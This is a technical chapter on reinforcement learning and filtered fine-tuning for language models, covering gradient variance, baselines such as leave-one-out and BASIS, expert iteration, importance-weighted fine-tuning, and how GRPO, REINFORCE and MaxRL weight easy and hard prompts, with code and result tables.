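A completion's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so its randomness grows with length. A single reward at the end multiplies the whole sum. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B and computed each answer's gradient for part of the last layer. The squared distance between an answer's gradient and the average grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length. This seems to conflict with what Li and colleagues saw within groups, although they used a proxy based on output probabilities instead of measuring gradients. Length may therefore not predict variance for a particular model.

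Small groups make the gradient estimate noisier because they average fewer gradients and because their baseline is less accurate. The leave-one-out mean has a variance of p(1 − p)/(K − 1), so the average squared weight is K/(K − 1) times what it would be with the exact mean reward p as the baseline. That factor is 2 for groups of two and 1.14 for groups of eight.

Rare successes make the updates intermittent. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, a group of eight has a 92 per cent chance of containing no pass, and then every leave-one-out weight is zero. If one sample passes, its weight is 1 and the other seven each get −1/7. The average over many groups is still correct, but it comes from the few groups with large updates.

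The choice of prompts also adds variance to the gradient. A batch with a geometry problem, a sorting function and a table lookup would give a different gradient from a batch with three other tasks, even with unlimited samples per prompt.

Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that variance was not a practical concern for language models. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each position, so they expected destructive updates to be much rarer than when training starts from random parameters. They tested this by varying a PPO setting that reduces variance but adds bias by relying more on a learned prediction of the reward. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on dialogue preferences, the reward was highest when the setting did not reduce variance at all, and it fell steadily as they reduced variance further.

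Their test concerns variance reduction that introduces bias, so it isn't evidence against an independent baseline. Long reasoning runs have since shown that a strong start isn't always enough. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on answers of up to 8,192 tokens. With group-mean baselines, the model learned for hundreds of steps before the gradient suddenly grew and accuracy fell sharply.

### Measuring the variance in a run

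One can measure the variance directly by repeating the gradient estimate at a frozen checkpoint:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts from the training mix, for example 64, and keep the run's temperature, grader and baseline.
2. Sample fresh completions, compute the batch gradient as the run would, and store it without updating the model.
3. Repeat this about 16 times with the same prompts and new completions.
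4. Compare the spread of the stored gradients with their mean.

Full gradients of a large model take too much space, so it is usual to keep one layer, or a fixed random projection of all of them. The function below takes one gradient per row:

```python
def noise_and_signal(G):
    mean = G.mean(0)
    noise = (G - mean).pow(2).sum() / (len(G) - 1)
    signal = mean.pow(2).sum() - noise / len(G)
    return noise, signal
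```

The subtraction in the fourth line is needed because scatter in the individual estimates makes their mean look longer than the true gradient. If the signal comes out negative, the measurement needs more repeats. The square root of noise over signal is the coefficient of variation, which He and colleagues use to compare methods whose gradients differ in size. For a single sample in the two-output example at a pass rate of 0.2, this ratio is 2 without a baseline and 1.5 with the mean reward as the baseline. Learning can still work when the ratio is above 1, because errors partly cancel over many steps. The ratio is therefore most useful for comparing two baselines on the same checkpoint and prompts.

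Seung, Lee and Ko (2025), in *Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar test for a method that perturbs parameters at random instead of sampling completions. They took 5,000 gradient estimates at a fixed point on each of three test functions with known gradients. The leave-one-out baseline gave a smaller error on all three.

Li and colleagues estimate the variance of the average gradient with less computation, using a single training batch. They take the average squared length of the completions' gradients, subtract the squared length of the average gradient, and divide by the number of completions minus one. The estimate relies on their proxy for gradient length and treats the completions as independent, so it is better for spotting a rising trend than for giving an exact figure.

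### More samples per prompt, or more prompts

A measurement on fixed prompts misses the variance that comes from the choice of prompts. Repeating it with new prompts each time gives the total variance, and subtracting the fixed-prompt variance leaves the between-prompt part. For a batch of n prompts with K completions each, Choi and colleagues prove that, with a given baseline and a fixed budget of nK completions, the within-prompt part is the same for any choice of n and K, while the between-prompt part grows in proportion to K. On that basis, one completion per prompt always gives the lowest variance.

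With a leave-one-out baseline, small groups also make the baseline noisier, which works in the other direction. Suppose a batch of 64 prompts with eight completions each has a noise of 4 on fixed prompts and 6 on fresh ones. Using the K/(K − 1) factor from above, one can estimate the noise of other divisions of the same 512 completions:

| Completions per prompt | Prompts | Within prompts | Between prompts | Total | Total with an exact baseline |
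|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 128 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 256 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 512 | not defined | 0.25 | not defined | 3.75 |

Here groups of four are slightly better than groups of eight. If the between-prompt variance had been much smaller, larger groups would have been better. These estimates assume that gradient length is unrelated to reward, so it is sensible to measure the variance at the preferred group size before changing a long run.

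Choi and colleagues checked the exact-baseline case on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They compared one completion per prompt with eight, keeping the total number of completions the same. Eight per prompt consistently gave more variance, and the gap was larger when the prompts covered several domains. The total excluded the eight extra completions used to estimate each prompt's baseline, which a real run would also have to generate.

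The sampling budget need not be divided equally across prompts. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) samples a few pilot completions for each prompt to estimate its pass rate, then allocates the rest of the budget to prompts whose pass rates fall within a chosen range. For a reward of 1 or 0 and a pass rate p, the reward's variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. The method keeps hard prompts that the model rarely passes, because their variance will grow as the model improves, and drops those the model has nearly solved. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives each prompt's gradient variance from its pass rate and number of samples, and uses that to divide the budget. High reward variance is desirable in these methods because when all of a prompt's completions earn the same reward, there are no better and worse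 completions to compare.

### Baselines that need one completion per prompt

The last column of the table shows why researchers are interested in baselines that do not come from a group. Ahmadian and colleagues describe the simplest, a running average of all rewards so far. REINFORCE++, a method from 2025, uses the average reward of the current batch. Both use the same baseline for easy and hard prompts. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, the average squared weight is 0.09 with an exact baseline and 0.25 with a batch average of 0.5. Other methods use either the prompt's results from earlier in training or the reward of one additional completion, generated by always taking the most probable token.

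Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, combine a record for each prompt with the results of the current batch. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt several times, which gives an initial pass rate p₀. As the model improves, that figure goes out of date, so the method predicts the new pass rate as

p₀ e^(1/β) / (p₀ e^(1/β) + 1 − p₀)

This is the pass rate of the best possible model under a KL penalty of strength β. An initial pass rate of 0.2 becomes 0.40 at β = 1 and 0.65 at β = 0.5. At each step the software picks the β that best fits the rewards in the batch. It then takes a weighted average of the other prompts' rewards, which in effect scales each prediction up if those rewards were higher than predicted and down if they were lower. Prompts with predictions very close to 0 or 1 get a baseline of zero.

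To test the predictions, Gong and colleagues took a partly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and estimated its true pass rates from 256 completions per prompt. Their baseline had a mean squared error 69 per cent below that of REINFORCE++, and lower than that of a group mean over eight completions. They then trained Qwen3-4B with three related update rules: GRPO; GPG, which has no importance ratios; and GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole completion. Every run sampled 512 completions per step. The last three columns give average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

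| Baseline | Completions per prompt | Steps | GRPO | GPG | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 8 | 300 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| None | 1 | 300 | 19.2 | 22.7 | 45.8 |
| Batch average (REINFORCE++) | 1 | 300 | 43.1 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| BASIS | 1 | 150 | 47.3 | 48.3 | 48.1 |

BASIS came within about two points of the eight-completion runs in roughly half the online training time (6.4 to 8.3 hours, compared with 14.0 to 15.5). These times exclude the initial sampling, and the comparison has no 150-step results for the other methods, so it is unclear how much time the baseline alone saves. Under GSPO, the plain batch average did better than BASIS, though it trained for twice as many steps.

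Starting from a capable model did not prevent damage when Qwen3-4B was trained without a baseline. Its average on five benchmarks outside mathematics fell from 68.2 to 60.9 after GRPO training with one completion and no baseline. GSPO without a baseline did far better on mathematics than the other two, so the damage also depends on the rest of the update.

BASIS chooses β using the same rewards from which it then subtracts the baselines, so each baseline depends slightly on its own completion. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't strictly cover this case, and suggest choosing β from the previous batch instead.

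Choi and colleagues avoid the initial sampling by predicting the pass rate from the model's internal activations with a linear regression, which they update during training. A completion's activations contain information about that completion, so using them to predict its own baseline would bias the gradient. They therefore sample two completions per prompt and predict each one's baseline from the other's activations. This keeps each baseline independent of the completion it is used for, but sampling the second completion offsets part of the saving.

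## Running filtered fine-tuning and expert iteration

In filtered fine-tuning, the engineer decides which completions to keep, how long to train on them, and whether to sample again from the trained model. There is no baseline to choose. Repeating the cycle of sampling, filtering, and training turns the method into expert iteration.

### Building the training set

A round starts with a model and a set of prompts. Lambert notes that the simplest option is to reuse the prompts from earlier supervised fine-tuning, though this can cause some overfitting. The engineer then samples n completions per prompt, commonly at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0 (a higher temperature makes the samples more varied). A larger n mainly helps with hard prompts. If each completion has a 5 per cent chance of passing, four samples have a 19 per cent chance of including at least one that passes, and thirty have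 a 79 per cent chance.

After grading the completions, the engineer selects which ones to train on. If the grader runs tests or checks answers, the obvious rule is to keep everything that passes. If it is a reward model that gives graded scores, the engineer can keep the best completion for each prompt, which is called best-of-n, or the K best from the whole pool. Lambert's worked example has five prompts with four completions each. Best-of-n keeps one completion per prompt, including one that scores only 0.6. Taking the five best overall keeps two completions for the third prompt and none for the fifth. This pooled rule raises the average score, but it relies on scores being comparable between prompts, and a reward model may simply score some kinds of prompt higher. Best-of-n doesn't compare scores between prompts, but it keeps a completion for every prompt even when all of them are bad.

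Graded scores can also determine how often an example appears in the dataset. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) does this for simulated robot control, adding an example once for each cutoff it exceeds. An example in the top 2 per cent appears three times, and one that meets only the top 10 per cent cutoff appears once. On three walking tasks with data of mixed quality, this raised the average score from 57.6 to 63.5. It made no clear difference on data from expert controllers.

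Lambert's companion code pairs each selection rule with a control that picks the same number of completions at random. If the selected set does no better than the random one, the grader adds nothing useful on those prompts. This check takes little compute and is worth running before the first long round.

Removing duplicates helps the model keep rare solutions, whether they are neat alternatives or hacks. In the earlier example, the model gives A a probability of 0.18, B 0.02 and C 0.80, and the grader accepts A and B. About nine in ten accepted samples are copies of A. Removing the duplicates leaves one copy each of A and B, so training pushes them towards equal probabilities.

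An easy prompt with 28 passes out of 30 fills 28 rows of the dataset, while a hard prompt with two passes fills two. A cap on the number of rows per prompt reduces the imbalance. The function below builds the dataset for one round with a 1-or-0 grader:

```python
import random

def build_round(prompts, sample, grade, n=16, cap=4):
    rows = []
    for x in prompts:
        ys = dict.fromkeys(sample(x) for _ in range(n))   # drops exact copies
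        passed = [y for y in ys if grade(x, y) == 1]
        kept = random.sample(passed, min(cap, len(passed)))
        rows += [(x, y) for y in kept]
    return rows
```

A real run should also store how many of the n samples passed for each prompt, because nobody can recover the pass rates from the finished dataset.

### How far best-of-n selection moves the model

There is a simple formula for the KL divergence between the selected completions and the model that generated them. Suppose no two completions have the same reward, and let v be the fraction of the model's completions that score below a given one. For a random completion, v is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n has density n vⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies a completion's probability by n vⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected completions. The average of log v for the best of n is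 −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.40 at n = 10 and 2.43 at n = 30, where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The compute for sampling grows in proportion to n, but the divergence grows only logarithmically.

If the model learns the best-of-4 distribution exactly in the first round, the best of four new samples in the second round has the same distribution as the best of 16 from the original model. Two rounds therefore give a divergence of 1.84 nats from the original model with eight samples per prompt instead of 16.

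When rewards can tie and the software breaks ties at random, the formula is an upper bound. With the 1-or-0 grader in the A, B, C example, best-of-4 raises the pass rate from 0.2 to 0.59 with a divergence of only 0.36 nats. But the bound assumes the run keeps a completion even when all n fail. If it drops those prompts, as most runs with a test-based grader would, every remaining completion is a pass, and the divergence is log(1/p) for any n. That is 1.61 nats at a pass rate of 0.2 and 4.6 at 0.01.

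### What training on the filtered set converges to

With a 1-or-0 grader, the accepted completions follow the distribution q from Dayan and Hinton's argument, which is the old probability times the reward, renormalised. In the example, dividing the products 0.18, 0.02 and 0 by the pass rate of 0.2 gives q values of 0.90, 0.10 and 0. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) states that supervised training on the accepted completions minimises the cross-entropy between q and the model. This cross-entropy is the entropy of q plus the KL divergence of q from the model. Only the KL divergence depends on the model, and it reaches zero when the model equals q.

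How close a run gets depends on how many steps it takes on each batch of samples. The table follows the three-completion model as it trains on a large stored set of accepted samples, with the same step size as in the earlier example:

| Steps on the stored set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
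| Limit | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first step follows the REINFORCE gradient up to a scale factor, and later steps move toward q. Drawing fresh samples before each of the ten steps would have given 0.93, 0.01 and 0.05 instead. A run that takes one small step per batch is therefore REINFORCE, while a run that trains until the loss flattens completes a full round of expert iteration. Most runs fall between these two, so a useful description of a run includes the number of steps per batch and the learning rate.

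Having no negative weights keeps the loss bounded, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that it also keeps the model closer to the one that generated the data. The model can therefore make only limited progress before it needs new samples.

A real dataset is finite, and the loss on it is lowest when the model reproduces its exact texts. If only one completion passed for some prompt, training to convergence gives that text a probability of 1. The number of passes over the data therefore needs a limit. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) stop training in each round when the average reward on separate validation prompts no longer improves.

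In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained two models for about ten epochs on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. With standard fine-tuning, the entropy of the models' next-token choices, a measure of how varied they are, fell markedly after each epoch. The best checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came after about four epochs, by which time its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, had dropped from 73.9 to 54.4. Training on a model's own samples would probably change it less than training on a supplied dataset, as they did, but the validation set should still include tasks outside the training domain.

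### Repeating the round

In the three-completion example, a second round would change nothing because every completion from the converged model passes. Real runs benefit from more rounds because training stops before the model matches q, and because a better model produces passing answers to prompts it used to fail.

Repetition also matters when a completion's reward is graded or random. Each full round multiplies each completion's probability by its average reward and renormalises, so after k rounds the probability is proportional to the original probability times the average reward to the power k. If a program passes a flaky test half the time, each round halves its probability relative to that of a program that always passes.

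Researchers developed several versions of this loop between 2017 and 2023. Singh and colleagues compare them with their own method, ReST-EM:

| Method | How it samples | What it keeps | Where each round of training starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration (Anthony and colleagues, 2017) | Tree search guided by the policy | The search's output | The policy that guided the search |
| STaR (2022) | One answer per problem, from the most probable tokens | Correct answers, plus correct answers written with a hint | The base model |
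| RAFT (2023) | Several completions for each prompt in a small batch | The highest-scoring completion per prompt | The current model |
| ReST-EM (2023) | Many random samples for the whole prompt set | Everything that passes | The base model |

Tree search produces training data that is better than the model's ordinary output, but it needs a way to judge unfinished answers. For problems the model failed to solve, STaR gives it the correct answer and asks for a solution that reaches it. When Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, they got many more solutions with faulty reasoning but a correct final answer, all of which pass a grader that checks only the final answer.

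If each round restarts from the base model, the newest model supplies the samples but its parameters are discarded. Singh and colleagues found that restarting did about as well on the training task as continuing from the previous round's model, and transferred much better to other tasks. Continuing reuses earlier training, so it can use fewer steps per round, but the model drifts further from the base model over successive rounds.

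Singh and colleagues experimented with Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 coding problems. Fine-tuning on the models' own filtered solutions improved results more than fine-tuning on human-written ones. Gains diminished after a couple of rounds, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting to a small set of problems. A sensible rule is therefore to stop when the pass rate stops rising on prompts kept out of the training set.

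The loop is still in use, although these methods and models are not. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI agents that search for information and write reports, describes supervised fine-tuning as a common "cold start" before online reinforcement learning, with training data taken either from a stronger model's correct solutions or from repeated rounds on the model's own output. Lambert's 2026 textbook calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods for preference training, and places it after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning on preferences, or reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. Like RAFT, his recipe selects completions by reward and fine-tunes the model on them, without tree search or hints. Some current implementations also mix in completions from several other models, but Lambert finds no established practice for doing this.

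### The expectation-maximisation reading

Singh and colleagues derive ReST-EM from expectation-maximisation, a method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Dayan and Hinton had connected this method to reinforcement learning. In ReST-EM, the grader's acceptance of an answer is observed, and the answer itself is hidden. The objective is the log-probability of acceptance, which is the logarithm of the pass rate.

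The expectation step requires the probability of each completion given that the grader accepted it. By Bayes' rule this distribution is again q, and sampling completions and keeping the accepted ones draws from q without calculating it. The maximisation step then fits the model to q by maximum likelihood, which is supervised fine-tuning. Any improvement in that fit raises the pass rate, by the inequality given with Dayan and Hinton's work, so the step does not have to reach the best fit. With many prompts, the guarantee covers the sum of the log pass rates, and the pass rate on an individual prompt can fall.

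The same framework covers graded rewards. Singh and colleagues let the probability of acceptance be any non-negative, non-decreasing function of the reward, so choosing this function is part of choosing the objective. A step function sets a reward threshold, and raising the threshold over successive training steps gives ReST, an earlier method. An exponential function gives reward-weighted regression.

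Among all distributions that contain only accepted completions, q has the smallest KL divergence from the old model. Filtering is therefore related to methods that maximise reward under a KL penalty. In *Rejection Sampling Based Fine Tuning Secretly Performs PPO*, Anil, Nagaraj and colleagues (2025) draw a similar connection for diffusion models, which generate output by removing noise step by step.

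### A lower bound on the average reward

Curated data often come from a person or another model, and a different argument covers that case. Let π_ref be whatever distribution produced the completions, and let u be the ratio π(y) / π_ref(y). The average reward of the model being trained is

J = Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ π_ref(y) u r(y)

as long as the model never generates a completion that π_ref could not. For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, because the curve 1 + log u touches the straight line u at u = 1 and lies below it everywhere else. Rewards of 1 and 0 are never negative, so replacing u can only lower the sum:

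J ≥ Σ π_ref(y) r(y) (1 + log u) = J_ref × (1 + average of log u over accepted completions)

J_ref is the average reward of the completions before filtering. Only the average of log π(y) over the accepted completions depends on the model's parameters, and supervised fine-tuning maximises this average. Qin and Springenberg take the bound from older work on reinforcement learning and conclude that supervised fine-tuning on curated data is reinforcement learning on a lower bound. They drop the terms that don't depend on the parameters, which leaves the gradient unchanged. But without those terms the right-hand side is never positive for a language model, so the inequality no longer gives an informative numerical bound.

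At the start of training on its own samples, the model equals π_ref, every u is 1, and the bound is exact. As the model moves, the ratios leave 1 and the gap opens. At u = 5, for example, 1 + log u is only 2.6. The table gives the bound for the same steps as before, next to the bound from the expectation-maximisation argument, which is J_ref times the exponential of the average log u:

| Steps on the stored set | True pass rate | Bound from u ≥ 1 + log u | Bound from expectation-maximisation |
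|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

Both bounds reach their maximum at the same model, q. In this example q passes every time, so a loose bound does no harm. It does harm when q is not the best policy, as in Qin and Springenberg's example with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. A reference policy pulls each equally often. The filter discards the failures, which all come from the left lever, so one third of the remaining pulls are left and two thirds are right. Supervised training copies those proportions and gets an average reward of 5/6, although always pulling right would get 1.

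### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by inserting a third distribution, s, which the engineer is free to choose:

J ≥ Σ π_ref(y) r(y) × s(y)/π_ref(y) × (1 + log(π(y)/s(y)))

The inequality becomes an equality when s equals the model being trained. In code, the change is to multiply each accepted completion's loss by s(y)/π_ref(y), treated as a constant. The method sets s to a slightly older copy of the model, which it updates periodically. If s were updated at every step without clipping, the gradient would be exactly ∇J, the REINFORCE gradient corrected for old samples. The method therefore brings supervised fine-tuning closer to off-policy REINFORCE without a baseline.

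In the lever example, suppose the software trains to convergence, updates s, and trains again on the same data. The share of right pulls rises from 2/3 to 4/5 to 8/9, and continues towards 1. Fresh sampling in each round would give the same sequence, so the weights reproduce the effect of new rounds without generating new data. However, they cannot supply completions that the dataset lacks. They can also become extreme, since a ratio of 1.01 per token multiplies to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Qin and Springenberg clip and shrink the weights to control this, which also loosens the bound. They warn that unlimited weights could in effect discard much of the filtered data.

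In their main language-model experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. The model scored 66.7 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7 for s1.1, which other researchers had produced by standard fine-tuning on the same data. That is a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the new model scored 64.1 per cent and s1.1 scored 60.6, or 63.6 when forced to think for longer. The two models scored about the same on MATH 500.

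The traces came from Google's Gemini, whose probabilities were not available, so Qin and Springenberg used the starting model as π_ref instead. The weights therefore measured how far the model had moved from its starting point, and the bound does not strictly apply. The method looks most attractive to teams that cannot draw new samples from the model that produced the traces, but those teams usually cannot get its probabilities either.

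Probability ratios between two copies of the model can also be used to limit how much training changes it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues propose a method that stops raising a token's probability once it is more than 28 per cent higher than under a recent copy of the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method averaged 47.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 48.0 for standard fine-tuning, but it kept the IFEval score at 73.0, while standard fine-tuning lowered it to 54.4.

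Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used Qin and Springenberg's framework to analyse dynamic fine-tuning, the method that multiplies the loss by the model's own probability. They prove that it corresponds to a choice of s with a tighter bound than standard fine-tuning whenever the model's probabilities differ between examples. They also argue that it drifts, because the examples the model already favours get ever more weight. Their remedy adds a small penalty on the KL divergence between the base model and the trained one. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with these average benchmark scores:

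| Training | Medicine, 10,000 examples | Medicine, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning with the KL penalty | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

With 10,000 medical examples, the weighting with the tighter bound scored below the untrained model. Adding the KL penalty to standard fine-tuning also did not help (31.0), so the gain came from combining the penalty with that weighting. With 30,000 mathematics examples, dynamic fine-tuning was slightly better without the penalty (27.7 against 27.2). A tighter bound is therefore a reason to try a weighting, but choosing between weightings still requires testing them on held-out tasks.

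## How each weighting treats easy and hard prompts

For a single prompt, the weightings compared earlier for a group of four all move the model in the same direction on average. A training set has thousands of prompts that share one set of parameters, so the relative size of each prompt's update also matters. Engineers usually choose the weights to reduce variance, but the choice also determines how much easy and hard prompts contribute to the total update.

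### A different function of the pass rate for each weighting

Davis and Recht show that when rewards are 1 or 0, these methods all perform gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over the prompts, where p is a prompt's pass rate and h is an increasing function. For REINFORCE, h(p) is p itself. For filtered fine-tuning that averages the accepted samples within each prompt, h(p) is approximately log p. For GRPO, h(p) is approximately the arcsine of √p, up to a constant factor.

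By the chain rule, one prompt's gradient is h′(p)∇p. The factor h′(p) is the prompt's emphasis, which multiplies the gradient REINFORCE would give that prompt, ∇p.

The logarithm follows from the REINFORCE gradient. With rewards of 1 and 0, ∇p is the sum of π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) over the accepted completions. Dividing by p gives

∇log p = ∇p / p = Σ (π(y | x) / p) ∇log π(y | x), summed over accepted y

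The ratios π(y | x) / p form the distribution q of accepted completions, so the right-hand side is the average of ∇log π over those completions. If a run samples a prompt until, say, two completions pass, then averages ∇log π over them, it gets an unbiased estimate of ∇log p however low the pass rate is.

Most runs draw a fixed number of samples M instead, and skip the prompt if none passes. When at least one does, the average gradient over the passes still has mean ∇p / p. At least one sample passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M, so the average gradient over all groups is

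(1 − (1 − p)^M) / p × ∇p

The fraction equals 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(M−1), which has M terms of at most 1 each, so the emphasis can't exceed M. At a pass rate of 0.01, the emphasis is about 3.9 with four samples, compared with 100 for the exact logarithm. With one sample, the method is REINFORCE without a baseline.

For GRPO, we can simplify the calculation by replacing the group's mean and standard deviation with their exact values. A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the mean leaves the average gradient unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation gives ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. In practice, the group's standard deviation is a noisy estimate, and the software adds a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht find that a larger constant brings the function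 being maximized closer to REINFORCE's.

### The emphasis in numbers

The table gives the emphasis at three pass rates. The rows for finite groups come from the formula above and from Davis and Recht's general formula, with GRPO's added constant set to zero.

| Weighting | Samples per prompt | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | any number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtered, averaged per prompt | unlimited | 100 | 2 | 1.1 |
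| Filtered, averaged per prompt | 16 | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Filtered, averaged per prompt | 4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | unlimited | 10 | 2 | 3.3 |
| GRPO | 16 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| GRPO | 4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

With groups of four, GRPO gives all three prompts almost equal weight, so on average it behaves much like REINFORCE with a larger learning rate. With larger groups, it gives more weight to the easiest and hardest prompts, and prompts the model has nearly solved get more weight than those it solves half the time.

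A prompt with high emphasis can still have a small gradient, because ∇p is small when nearly every sample passes or nearly every sample fails. In the two-output model used to study baselines, ∇p is p(1 − p). With unlimited samples, the gradients at the three pass rates are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.09 for REINFORCE, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.30 for GRPO, and 0.99, 0.50 and 0.10 for the logarithm. GRPO's gradient is largest for prompts of medium difficulty, although its emphasis is lowest there. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives the same pattern for full models by rewriting GRPO's objective as a contrast between passing and failing completions, multiplied by √(p(1 − p)) for each prompt.

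Davis and Recht also show how to choose h first and then find the weights. If s of the other M − 1 completions pass, a passing completion gets the weight h′(s / (M − 1)) and a failing one gets zero. For a smooth h, the run's objective approaches the chosen one as M grows. The logarithm needs a cap because its derivative is infinite at zero.

### Pooling the samples or averaging within each prompt

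Filtered fine-tuning approximates the logarithm only if each prompt's accepted samples are averaged before the prompts are combined. Data code often instead collects the accepted samples from all prompts in one list, shuffles it, and gives every sample the same weight.

The earlier pair of prompts had 28 and two passes out of 30. In a pooled dataset, the hard prompt gets about 7 per cent of the weight, but it gets half if the code averages within each prompt first. For a large dataset, the pooled gradient is approximately the sum of ∇p over the prompts divided by the sum of their pass rates. This is the gradient of the logarithm of the average pass rate, and it points in the same direction as REINFORCE's gradient. Averaging within each prompt first gives the gradient of the average of the log pass rates instead.

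The cap on rows per prompt in the earlier `build_round` function gives something in between. With 16 samples per prompt and no duplicates, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 gets the same emphasis as one with 0.9 if there is no cap. It gets 3.6 times as much with a cap of four rows, and 13 times as much with a cap of one. A cap that someone added to save disk space therefore changes the objective. An engineer who prefers to keep every row can set the weights explicitly:

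```python
from collections import Counter

n_rows = Counter(x for x, y in rows)
weights = [1 / n_rows[x] for x, y in rows]   # equal total weight per prompt
```

These comparisons apply to the early steps of training on a dataset. If a model has enough capacity and trains until it fits every prompt's accepted samples, it learns the same policy with either weighting.

The choice of prompts has a similar effect. Drawing hard prompts twice as often doubles their emphasis. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) proves that every rule for sampling prompts under GRPO corresponds to its own objective, and that uniform sampling gives the arcsine. A curriculum that concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty therefore changes the objective as well as saving samples.

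### The case for the logarithm

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues argue for maximising the logarithm of the pass rate, which they treat as the likelihood of a correct answer. They argue that supervised classifiers already maximise the logarithm of that likelihood, and that reinforcement learning maximises the plain pass rate only because sampling makes it hard to differentiate through the answer.

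Their analysis uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes. The gradient of log p equals the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on without end. REINFORCE keeps only the pass@1 term. Averaging over the successes among M samples keeps the first M terms, which gives the capped emphasis derived above. More samples per prompt only reduce gradient noise in REINFORCE, but when averaging over successes they also bring the objective closer to log p.

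The method, MaxRL, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For a group of four samples with one pass, MaxRL's weights are 3, −1, −1 and −1. GRPO's weights are smaller but have the same proportions, so the two methods differ only in how much each group counts. When no sample passes, MaxRL makes no update. Tajwar and colleagues prove that skipping the subtraction in those groups removes one term from the series, so with four samples, the emphasis at a pass rate of 0.01 is about 3.0 instead of 3.9.

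The researchers first tested MaxRL on image classification, where exact maximum likelihood training is possible. The model sampled a class label and earned a reward of 1 if it was right. Starting from random parameters, with a pass rate of about 0.1 per cent, REINFORCE made almost no progress even with 1,024 samples per image. With the same number of samples, MaxRL came close to ordinary cross-entropy training. A language model rarely starts with such a low pass rate on every prompt, and the researchers note that REINFORCE may have failed here because the model was trained from scratch.

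Two further experiments used a transformer with 3 million parameters that learned to solve mazes, and SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model, trained for up to 50 epochs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both drew 128 samples per prompt. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with PKPO, a method that here trains directly on pass@16, as a further comparison:

| Task and attempts allowed | GRPO | PKPO | MaxRL |
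|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, 1 attempt | 39.6 | 74.5 | 84.4 |
| Mazes, 256 attempts | 43.0 | 77.9 | 94.3 |
| School mathematics, 1 attempt | 29.3 | 30.7 | 33.2 |
| School mathematics, 1,024 attempts | 48.8 | 75.9 | 83.4 |

On school mathematics, MaxRL's gain is modest for a single attempt and very large for many. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-attempt scores after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook them at about 30. A team with the budget for only a short run might therefore have chosen GRPO.

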